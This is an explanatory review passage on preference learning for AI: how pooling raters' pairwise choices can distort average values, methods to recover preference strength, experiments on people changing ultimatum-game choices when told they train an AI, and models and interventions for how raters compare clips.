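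Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value a group can lose this way. They put all values between 0 and 1 and multiply the gaps between them by a number β, which measures how reliably raters pick the better answer. With β at 4, the example becomes a group in which 70% value A at 0.25 and B at 0, while 30% value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B, so B's average is 1.7 times A's. A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all possible groups, of the best possible average value to the average value the method achieves.

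With one comparison per rater, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The bound is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when β is 4 and 5.0 when β is 10. The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their choices give less information about how strongly they prefer an answer. A rater who almost never makes a mistake picks the better answer whether the gap is large or small. With two answers, a pooled fit comes close to the bound when a large majority barely prefers A and a small minority prefers B as strongly as possible.

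For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum possible, even if the developer doesn't limit how far the system drifts from its starting point. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently, the distortion has no upper bound for a given β.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion stays close to the minimum in all these settings. But it would still choose A in the houseplant example, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons. It limits the worst losses but does not recover the average value. The bounds also describe the worst groups anyone could construct, so they are a poor guide to what a typical developer loses.

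### Asking the same rater again

Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish the two groups that both choose A 51.7% of the time. In the divided group, two different raters disagree 49.9% of the time, but the same rater changes their answer 28.6% of the time. In the group where everyone prefers A by 0.07, both figures are 49.9%.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the difference between these two rates measures lasting disagreement between people. When the only data are anonymous forced choices, an even split could mean that everyone wavers, that half the raters firmly prefer each answer, or that nobody has a preference and they all guess. Asking the same raters again identifies the lasting disagreement, and letting them abstain shows how many have no preference. The paper tests this only on synthetic data. A developer applying it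 would need both rates for the same questions, so InstructGPT's figures for agreement between raters cannot be combined with the repeat rate from the memory study.

Two answers per rater can reveal a division without showing which option has the higher average value. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that no fixed number of repetitions is always enough to determine this. Let p be one rater's chance of picking A over B. With d comparisons per rater, the developer can learn the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵈ across the group. But the gap in value between A and B for each rater is ln(p/(1 − p)), which no finite combination of those powers reproduces exactly. So for any d, some pair of groups will produce the same data even though their average values favour different options.

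The remaining error shrinks exponentially as repetitions increase. If Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the developer wants to detect, the number of repetitions per rater only has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that this growth is necessary and sufficient. The number of raters still has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/Δ².

The number of repetitions required depends heavily on how the developer combines the answers. The obvious method estimates each rater's gap, caps each estimate at the largest possible gap, and averages the results. The cap biases the average, and the repetitions required grow at least as fast as 1/Δ². Ignoring constants, when Δ is 0.01, 1/Δ² is 10,000, while log(1/Δ) is about 4.6.

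One of the better methods gives a rater who picks A in w of d comparisons an estimated gap of

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w))

Unlike ln(w/(d − w)), this stays finite when a rater picks A every time. In the houseplant example, its average over unlimited raters would still favour A if each rater made four comparisons, and would narrowly favour B if each made five. Another method varies the number of repetitions at random, so that most raters see a question only once or twice. In one set of simulations, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per rater per task.

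Aiyer and Shao also tested the methods on simulated groups based on 140,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The obvious method needed many more repetitions in the harder groups, while the others still performed well. Real data of this kind offer little chance for repetition. In January 2024, Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

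The main weakness of this approach is that it assumes a rater's repeated answers are independent. Someone who sees the same two houseplant answers five times will probably remember their first choice and repeat it, so five identical answers may reflect memory rather than a strong preference. Gölz and colleagues allow one person's answers to be related in any way, and their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning under that looser assumption, however many comparisons each rater makes. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recovers average values by assuming something different, which Aiyer and Shao describe as symmetry in how people's values differ. The lopsided preferences in the houseplant example would not satisfy that assumption.

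### Offering three answers

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that a single choice per rater can be enough if the question offers three options. Suppose half of raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. With only two options, answers of different lengths will split the group 50–50 whether raters care a great deal about length or not at all.

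A choice among a short, a medium and a long answer would distinguish a group that doesn't care about length from one that is divided over it, because people with strong preferences on either side rarely choose the medium answer. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the choices. If each step up in length raises an answer's value by 1 for one side and lowers it by 1 for the other, the medium answer gets 24% of the choices. If each step changes the value by 3, it gets 5%.

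Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice from each of an unlimited number of raters can reveal the whole distribution of tastes, and therefore the average. The theorem assumes that values are weighted sums of known features, that those features vary enough, and that raters' tastes are unrelated to the questions they receive. It also assumes that each rater's choices follow the logit formula. If raters tend to favour the middle option because of its position, a divided group could look indifferent.

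The developer also has to fit a model with hidden groups, because vote splitting still distorts a single set of values fitted to three-way choices. The researchers' method, EM-DPO, estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group, trains a separate model for each group with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. They tested it on simulated raters, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater made one choice between phrases. The table shows the percentage of each personality's choices that the best model for that personality predicted correctly.

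| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

The third option helped with the opposed personalities, but the results were still far worse than those of a developer who knew the groups. Information that could in theory be extracted from unlimited raters may be hard to get from a realistic number. Many different pairwise comparisons by the same person can also identify that person's tastes, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward model.

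### Measuring strength by response time

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence accumulates faster when the gap in value between the options is larger. If we ignore decision times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If both groups in the houseplant example use the same threshold, the minority will take about half as long to decide as the majority.

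Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover the average value from one anonymous choice per rater. They weight each choice by a function of its response time, designed so that the weighted choices average out to the average gap. The function depends on the threshold, which they estimate from how often very fast responses occur. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add useful information to choices when preferences are strong, where the logistic curve is flattest.

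The method may be hard to apply to chatbot answers, which take much longer to read than to choose between. Fast readers and careless raters would both appear to have strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for processing time and for thresholds that differ between people, but their main result assumes a shared threshold. *ResponseRank* cites evidence that response times often track differences in value, but using them helped little in its own test on chatbot comparisons.

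### The case for pooling

All of these designs are meant to recover the average value, which may not be what a developer wants. Choosing B in the houseplant example would overrule 70% of raters because the other 30% feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also give an example in which ignoring strong preferences does harm. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on pooled choices makes the chatbot mention it less. The few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. A developer might want to give extra weight to a strong need but not to a strong opinion, and can't tell the two apart from the choices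 alone.

Pooling can also contradict the majority. If the 70% preferred A by 0.5 instead of 1, A would win only 44% of comparisons and the pooled fit would rank B first. A pooled fit gives stronger preferences some extra weight, and the logistic curve determines how much. Someone who defends pooling as a fair compromise has to explain why this curve sets the right weight.

A stronger defence is that nobody knows how to compare one person's strength of preference with another's. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting procedure can satisfy a short list of basic fairness and efficiency conditions. Echenique and colleagues cite work from 1977 by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who traced this result to the assumption that values cannot be compared across people. If values can be compared, averaging them makes sense, but they need a common unit. Echenique and colleagues get one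 by assuming that everyone has the same threshold, and Aiyer and Shao by assuming that everyone has the same β.

The gaps of 1 and 4 in the houseplant example depend on such an assumption, because a larger gap with proportionally larger errors produces the same choices. Both groups may care equally, with the majority making errors four times as large, perhaps because its members are reading in a second language. On the minority's scale, the majority would then prefer A by 4, and the average would favour A by 1.6. Repeating the questions would not show which explanation is right.

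### How large the effect is on real data

None of these studies measures how often pooling puts chatbot answers in the wrong order for real raters. Echenique and colleagues came closest, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. They estimated how each person weighed money against delay, averaged the results, and compared this average with a pooled fit. On a scale where 1 means the same relative weights, the pooled fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, and the method with response times reached 0.998. Pooling caused a small error in this task, which had only two features.

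Chidambaram and colleagues provide less direct evidence from simulated raters, whose answers followed real opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. A single pooled model predicted the choices of each country's raters with 68% to 75% accuracy. Models trained separately for each country reached 70% to 78%, an advantage of at most 2.5 points in any country, and in Mexico the pooled model did slightly better. But accuracy counts every choice equally, so this test could miss a minority's strong preferences.

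Siththaranjan and colleagues found a much larger effect in Anthropic's early preference dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of data. Another version, which scored each answer by the low end of an estimated range of values, cut the rate to 13.4%. Mixing two standards can therefore do serious harm, but these standards came from the developer's instructions, not from differences in what raters valued.

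Measuring how differences between raters affect the pooled result would require many choices from each person. The Community Alignment dataset has dozens of choices per rater, which could be enough for a rough test. A researcher could estimate each rater's values, average them, and check how often a model fitted to everyone's choices together ranks the answers differently from that average. This would still mean assuming that raters who choose more consistently care more.

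## What people do when told that their choices train an AI

Raters who choose with the learner in mind could mislead a developer, but this matters in practice only if knowing about the training changes what people choose. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have tested whether it does in a series of experiments with the ultimatum game, a standard way of studying fairness.

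Two players divide a sum of money, $10 in the first of these experiments. The proposer suggests a split, such as $7 for the proposer and $3 for the responder. If the responder accepts, both get those amounts; otherwise, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. A person who rejects more offers while training an AI therefore gives up money to do so.

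### Rejecting money to train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, reported two preregistered online experiments. Each participant played the responder for 24 rounds, 12 with an AI proposer and 12 with a human one. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed offers of $3 or less as unfair. The groups differed in what they were told about training.

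| Group | People | What the researchers told them about AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, control | 103 | Nothing |
| Experiment 1, training | 110 | Their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a follow-up session |
| Experiment 2, control | 101 | Nothing |
| Experiment 2, training for self | 127 | Their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a follow-up session |
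| Experiment 2, training for others | 107 | Their responses would train an AI that other participants would meet but they would not |

In every round, participants in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would help train an AI. The researchers did not say how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

The paper shows acceptance rates in graphs without stating the percentages, but its t-statistics and group sizes allow a rough estimate of the difference between groups. The table gives the reduction in acceptance in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differ from one another.

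| Comparison | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, training against control | 0.36 (p = 0.01) | No clear difference (p = 0.58) |
| Experiment 2, training for self against control | 0.62 (p < 0.001) | 0.47 (p < 0.001) |
| Experiment 2, training for others against control | 0.69 (p < 0.001) | 0.29 (p = 0.04) |
| Experiment 2, training for self against training for others | No clear difference (p = 0.69) | No clear difference (p = 0.18) |

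The effect in the first experiment is modest. If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, a random person from the training group would accept fewer unfair offers than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In the second experiment, the figure is 67% to 69%. People training an AI for themselves got the same instruction in both experiments, and the difference between their effect sizes (0.36 and 0.62) is small enough to be due to chance.

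In the second experiment, people in the training groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers had classed as fair. Most of this difference probably came from $4 offers, which still leave the proposer with $6. These participants seem to have raised the minimum they would accept, and an AI trained on their choices would learn to predict that people insist on a more equal split than they normally do.

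Participants in the first experiment could have been acting out of self-interest. The bonus was 5% of the responder's share in one randomly drawn round for the first session and 15% for the follow-up. If each offer amount came up equally often, rejecting every unfair offer lowered a participant's expected bonus by 5 cents. An AI that later offered them $1 more would add 15 cents to their bonus if one of its rounds was drawn. In WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an article from the institute that funded the work, Kool said that people thought it was worth losing a little at first to earn more in the next session.

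Self-interest probably does not explain most of the effect, because in the second experiment people who would never meet the AI rejected about as many unfair offers as people who would. But self-interest could still have played some part. With groups of this size, the data are consistent with a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, which is almost half the effect of training itself.

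Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that an unfair offer was worth at most 15 cents and that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so participants might not have given up $50 to train an AI. The low stakes seriously limit claims about how much people will sacrifice for fairness, but they matter less for RLHF, where misreporting a preference usually costs a rater nothing.

### After the training has ended

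Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended the work to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and told others nothing about training. Across the five experiments, people who were training the AI changed their choices to make its proposals fairer, whether or not they could benefit.

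The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that this time their responses would not train an AI. People who had trained an AI the first time kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

Habit is one possible reason, but a single earlier session is not much time to form one. Participants may instead have decided during that session what counts as an acceptable offer and kept to it. They may also have wanted to appear consistent, or doubted that the training had stopped. A comparison between the groups in the second session is also reliable only if similar people from each group accepted the invitation.

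Whatever the reason, the result counts against the idea that people reject unfair offers only to teach the AI. If that were their only motive, they would have no reason to keep rejecting them once the training had ended. The result also means that telling raters the training is over may not show a developer what they would have chosen if they had never trained the AI. Someone who has spent weeks producing training data may apply the same standards to an evaluation, even when told that it has a different purpose, so new raters would be a safer comparison.

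### When self-interest favours accepting

In the 2024 experiments, fairness and self-interest could both lead to the same choices, since an AI that learns to make fair proposals is also a better partner for the person who trained it. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated the two motives by changing what the AI learned. Across three experiments, some participants were told that they would train an AI to respond to proposals, and others were told nothing about training. In a follow-up session, the AI would respond either to the participant's own proposals or to other people's.

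If the AI was going to respond to a participant's own proposals, a selfish participant should have accepted every offer. Accepting a $2 offer earns money immediately and teaches the AI to accept $2 offers, so the AI should later accept when the participant proposes to keep $8. Rejecting the $2 offer gives up that money and trains an AI that will be harder to exploit.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. On this reading, social norms prompt a quick rejection, while working out the more profitable strategy would take thought.

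The result is good evidence against self-interest but weaker evidence about intuition. A participant could think carefully about what the AI will learn and deliberately teach it to refuse unfair treatment, even though this costs money. Others may have wanted to maximise their earnings but not noticed that a generous responder now would become an easy target later. Choices alone cannot distinguish these people from those who rejected on impulse. Measuring whether people reject fewer offers when they have to think for longer, or asking them what they expect the AI to learn, would test the claim about intuition more directly.

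### People who read the notice and people who don't

Participants in the 2023 training groups saw a reminder in every round, but most people who supply training data get something more like a consent form. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) examined three ways in which asking for consent could change the data: the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, knowing about the training may change behaviour, or the change may depend on whether people read the details.

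The first of two experiments varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices, which led to similar reading times and changes in behaviour.

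The researchers conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data only when people engage with the information. This may be right, but participants chose whether to read it. Those who read consent notices may be more conscientious or more concerned about fairness, and might have rejected more offers even without the notice. To isolate the effect of reading, the researchers would have to assign some people to read the details and others not to. The CDM Lab, the research group behind these studies, lists the paper as submitted, so it may still change in peer review.

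If the conclusion holds, a dataset can mix two kinds of choices without recording which is which. If 20% of raters read a training notice and all pick houseplant answer B because of it, A's share of the comparisons falls from 62% to 49.6%, which puts B ahead. But a real notice probably wouldn't make every reader choose the same answer.

### Why people changed their choices

At least five explanations fit some of these results. People may want better offers from the AI later, or they may want to teach it a norm of fairness for everybody's benefit. They may want to look fair to whoever is watching, or behave as they think the experimenters hope. The mention of training may also simply make them think more about fairness. Kool leans towards something like this last explanation in WashU's article on the 2024 experiments. He suggests that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency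 to reject unfair offers, and that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The researchers had not asked them about their motives.

The table shows what each explanation predicts about rejections of unfair offers, compared with rejections by people who have never trained an AI. The test with an AI that nobody will meet comes from the article on the group's funding, which reports results very similar to those in the other training groups but gives no figures.

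| Explanation | AI that only others will meet | AI that nobody will meet | After training has ended | AI that will answer the participant's own proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better offers later | No change | No change | No change | Fewer rejections |
| Teaching a norm | More | No change | No change | More |
| Looking fair | More | More | More, if people still feel watched | More |
| Pleasing the experimenters | More | More | Unclear | More |
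| Fairness comes to mind | More | More | More, if the standard sticks | More |
| What happened | More | More | More | People rejected unfair offers |

Self-interest does not explain these results well. It could explain why participants trained an AI that only others would meet, if they expected others to do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it by removing the follow-up session, so that nobody could expect a favour in return. But expected favours would not explain why people rejected offers when the AI was learning to respond to their own proposals.

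The idea that people want to teach the AI a norm explains the results better, since people trained an AI for strangers as readily as for themselves. But it doesn't easily explain the result for an AI that nobody would meet, or why the behaviour continued after training. The finding that the behaviour continued deserves more weight because it comes from a peer-reviewed paper. The other result comes from a news article, and participants may not have believed that an AI would be trained and then never used.

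A wish to look fair could have influenced the results of the 2023 experiment. Only the groups told about training saw a webcam, which people associate with being watched, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of the webcam. An additional group that saw the webcam but was not told about training would have made this possible.

Other research shows that people will lose money to make a good impression. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered a question, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. Those who were told that a member of the research team would review their use of AI followed fewer recommendations and got fewer final answers right, even though their pay depended only on performance. They presumably wanted to look capable rather than fair, so the study is only an analogy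 for choices that train an AI.

Participants may also have been trying to please the experimenters, which is harder to rule out. Someone who sees the same reminder 24 times could reasonably guess that the study is about how people train AI, and rejecting a $2 offer is an obvious way to be a good trainer. Two findings count somewhat against this explanation. People who opted into training without reading the details did not change their behaviour, although they knew that an AI would learn from them. Participants in the 2023 experiments also responded in much the same way to AI and human proposers, even though they were told in every round which kind they were facing. Neither finding is conclusive, because people who read the details had more clues about what the researchers wanted, and participants in the 2023 experiments may not have known how they were expected to treat an AI proposer. Treiman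 and colleagues also suggest that people may feel less pressure to meet expectations online than in a laboratory.

The remaining explanation is that the notice brings fairness to mind. If so, the notice helps to construct people's preferences, as the wording of a survey question can, rather than prompting them to reject offers in order to influence the AI. This matters for correcting the data, because a model that treats people as teachers would try to infer what each rejection was meant to teach the AI, even though people may not have meant to teach it anything.

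### Reactions outside the laboratory

The best-known case of people deliberately training an AI is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users set out to teach it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay as a sign that people who can train a system change their behaviour to suit their motives. Nobody paid these users or asked them to be fair, so a wish to please researchers can't explain what they did. But they were a self-selected group who enjoyed the provocation, and the case can't show how common such behaviour is or what they would have written to a chatbot that did not learn.

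People whose work becomes training data can also respond by withholding it. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied contributors to the photography site Unsplash whose works were used to train commercial AI, and noted that creators can limit access to existing work, change what they make next, or stop making anything. A rater who objects to a project can similarly refuse certain questions or leave, and the dataset then reflects only those who stay. In *Opting In?* most participants agreed to the training, which limited how much refusals could distort the data, but they were playing for small sums and had no work of their own to protect.

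### From splitting money to comparing answers

Telling people that their choices train an AI probably has a more visible effect when they accept or reject $2 than when they compare two chatbot answers. Almost everyone recognises a $2 share of $10 as unfair, and rejecting it makes that objection clear. A rater who wants chatbots to be more honest can't express this as clearly by choosing between two passages about houseplants, both of which may be honest. Raters may also want to teach different things. Treiman and colleagues warn that people have different ideas of fairness, and that their attempts to teach an AI could conflict in situations without an agreed definition. Such attempts might partly cancel out in pooled data, whereas in the ultimatum game they all pushed in one direction.

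Raters also know more about the learner than the participants did. The 2023 paper predicts that people will adapt to whatever they hear about how an AI learns. For example, they might punish an AI more if they knew it was trying to maximise its own earnings. In RLHF, raters get some of this information from the developer's instructions, which describe the qualities the system should have. Professional raters who study long instructions are probably more like the participants who read the details, while chatbot users who once accepted the terms of service are more like those who didn't.

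The control group also differs from raters, because its participants were deciding what to accept for themselves, while raters usually judge answers on behalf of other users. Raters may therefore already be thinking about how a chatbot ought to behave, so reminding them that their choices train one might do little to change those choices.

Even when a reminder changes people's choices, the choices made without it are not necessarily better data. Treiman and colleagues describe the shift as a problem for systems meant to learn unbiased representations of people's preferences. But someone may accept $2 because it is better than nothing and still believe that an AI should never offer so little. Similarly, a rater might enjoy a flattering answer but pick a franker one because they think chatbots shouldn't flatter people. That choice would help a developer who wants to know how people think a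 chatbot should behave, but mislead one who wants to predict which answers users will enjoy.

A direct test would tell some raters, chosen at random, that their choices will train a chatbot and tell the others that their choices will only be used for research, then give both groups the same pairs of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in A's win rate from 62% to 56%, the researchers would need about 1,050 independent comparisons in each group, and more if each rater made several. They could also ask raters which answer they would rather receive and which one a chatbot ought to give. If telling raters about the training moved their choices towards the answer they think a chatbot ought to give, they would be using their choices to say how the system should behave.

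## Whether to change the statistical model or train the raters

When raters don't choose the way a choice model assumes, a developer can look for a model that describes them better or try to get them to choose that way. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly on tasks with many steps, such as driving a van across a map. Someone comparing two short clips of such a task might judge them by what happened in each clip or by how good the driving was, and the two standards can favour different clips.

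### Partial return and regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studied this difference with a delivery game played on a grid. In a simplified version, each move by the van subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 44. A rater compares two clips of three moves each.

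| | Clip 1: towards the goal | Clip 2: away from the goal, to a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected in the clip | −3 | −2 |
| Moves left to the goal | 3 | 9 |
| Best possible total from here, including the clip | 44 | 39 |
| Points lost compared with the best play | 0 | 5 |

The first row is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. RLHF developers usually assume that raters respond to this number. With partial return as the value in the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the coin clip 73% of the time. Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to the last row, the regret:

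regret = best total from the start − (points in the clip + best total from the end)

If the rater responds to regret, they pick the coin clip less than 1% of the time.

When chance affects the outcome, regret measures the quality of the decisions and leaves out luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

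Knox and colleagues tested which number people respond to by teaching volunteers a fuller version of the game, with points expressed as dollars, and asking each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 choices by 50 people remained. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability (geometric mean) assigned to the person's answer was therefore 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret predicted people's choices only modestly better than partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, which partial return cannot explain.

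The researchers then learned the rewards from the choices and trained a van on them. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The test favored partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help it. Without those comparisons, partial return produced vans that did worse than one moving at random.

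Partial return needed this help because it doesn't determine the zero point of the rewards. If the developer adds 2 points to the reward for every move, both three-move clips gain 6 points, so the model predicts the same choices. But each move now earns a point instead of losing one, and the van does best by driving around forever. An unknown zero point doesn't matter when raters compare answers to the same prompt, but it can teach a system to avoid the goal when reaching it ends the task. Regret avoids this problem because the change in rewards also changes which moves are best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify the best behaviour.

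They also show that partial return can fail even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10, and playing safe earns nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if winning paid only 9. In both cases, raters who judge only outcomes would rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so we couldn't tell from their choices whether to gamble.

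The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good play, which is less likely in fields they don't know well. It also takes more computing, because the learner has to re-estimate the best play for every set of rewards it tries.

### The cost of misreading people

A wrong model of how people behave can do more harm than the biases it leaves out. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who departed from perfect planning in eight ways, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. A learner observed each simulated person's actions and estimated what the person wanted.

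The learner could interpret a person's behaviour fairly well when its model included their bias, but its estimates became much worse when the model treated them as rational apart from random errors. In some cases, ignoring the behaviour altogether would have given better estimates. For example, a person might walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that models this person as nearly rational would infer that they value the small reward almost as much as the large one.

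Biases can even help a learner that accounts for them. Seven of the eight kinds, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way whatever they valued, but those who planned less far ahead behaved differently if they cared a lot about speed, so the learner could infer what they valued.

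The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. A learner that modeled a person as short-sighted, but was wrong about how far ahead they looked, often did much better than one that modeled their errors as random. Chan and colleagues conclude that learning how people err is probably easier than making people act rationally. But they also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, if this would give the learner more information.

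These results come from simulated people whose actions the learner observed step by step. A comparison between two options reveals much less, so the effect may differ in size in RLHF. Another reason for caution about more realistic models is Milli and Dragan's result that a model can predict people better and still be worse at inferring what they want.

### Three ways to change how raters answer

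In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how raters turn their values into choices between clips, without changing what they valued in the game. They tested three interventions, again using the delivery game and teaching every participant its true rewards.

The researchers showed 39 people each clip's partial return and 43 others each clip's regret, while a control group of 42 saw only the clips. They didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. This was a proof of concept, because a developer can calculate the numbers only if it already knows the rewards it is trying to learn.

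Ten people learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate a simplified form of regret, and ten in a control group learned only the game. Each trained group then practised on 18 pairs of clips. The researchers gave no guidance on the first six pairs. They then explained the rule and marked the next six answers right or wrong. Before the last six, which they also marked, they told people which mistakes to avoid. For example, they warned the partial return group against choosing a van because it looked likely to score more later.

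**Rewording the question.** The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices based on partial return, they asked a second group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage choices based on regret, they asked a third group, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

The researchers repeated the training experiment with a different game for the final choices, and the rewording experiment with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Each follow-up had ten people per group. Because the tunnels introduce luck, the researchers also tested a third model, change in expected return. Under this model, a clip's score depends on the points collected and where the van ended up, including any luck, whereas under regret it depends only on whether entering the tunnel was wise.

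The table shows how many choices matched a strict version of the target model, which always picks the clip with the better number. The last column shows whether rewards learned from the influenced group's choices led to nearly optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's.

| Intervention and target | Control group | Influenced group | Significant shift towards the target? | Learned rewards |
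|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Showing regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training on partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training on regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training on partial return, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training on regret, new game | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | Better |
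| Rewording for partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Rewording for regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | Better |
| Rewording for change in expected return, with tunnels | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | Better |
| Rewording for regret, with tunnels | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

The significance tests compared how probable each group's choices were under the target model. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test for the first experiment and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the others, in which all groups judged the same pairs of clips. They used graphs to assess the learned rewards, without a significance test.

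Showing the number and training in the same game clearly changed people's choices. Rewording the question had a weaker effect and moved choices significantly towards the intended target only for partial return. With tunnels, the question meant to encourage choices based on change in expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead moved choices significantly towards regret.

### Why some interventions failed

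Training people on partial return made their choices match the model much better, but the rewards learned from those choices were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the unknown zero point. In most pairs, both clips had three moves, so the choices gave little information about whether moving was good or bad in itself. When they added 50 artificial comparisons between a van that reached the goal early and one that was still driving, the partial-return model learned good rewards more often. Their conclusion that all the training led to better learned rewards contradicts their own table of results.

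The partial-return model learned well from people trained on regret, even though it wrongly assumes they chose by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when raters choose by regret and the developer assumes partial return. The learned "reward" for a move then measures how far the move falls short of the best one. The best moves get zero and all others get less, so the van can drive well by picking the highest-scoring move each time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this may explain their result, but they did not test it.

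Regret training did not carry over to the new game. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On seven-point scales, people trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and felt less able to calculate the measure they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0). Fatigue may be only part of the explanation, since 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. Choices in the control group already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation.

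The learned rewards improved in the new game even though regret training had not changed how well people's choices matched the model. With ten people per group and no significance test, this improvement could be due to chance.

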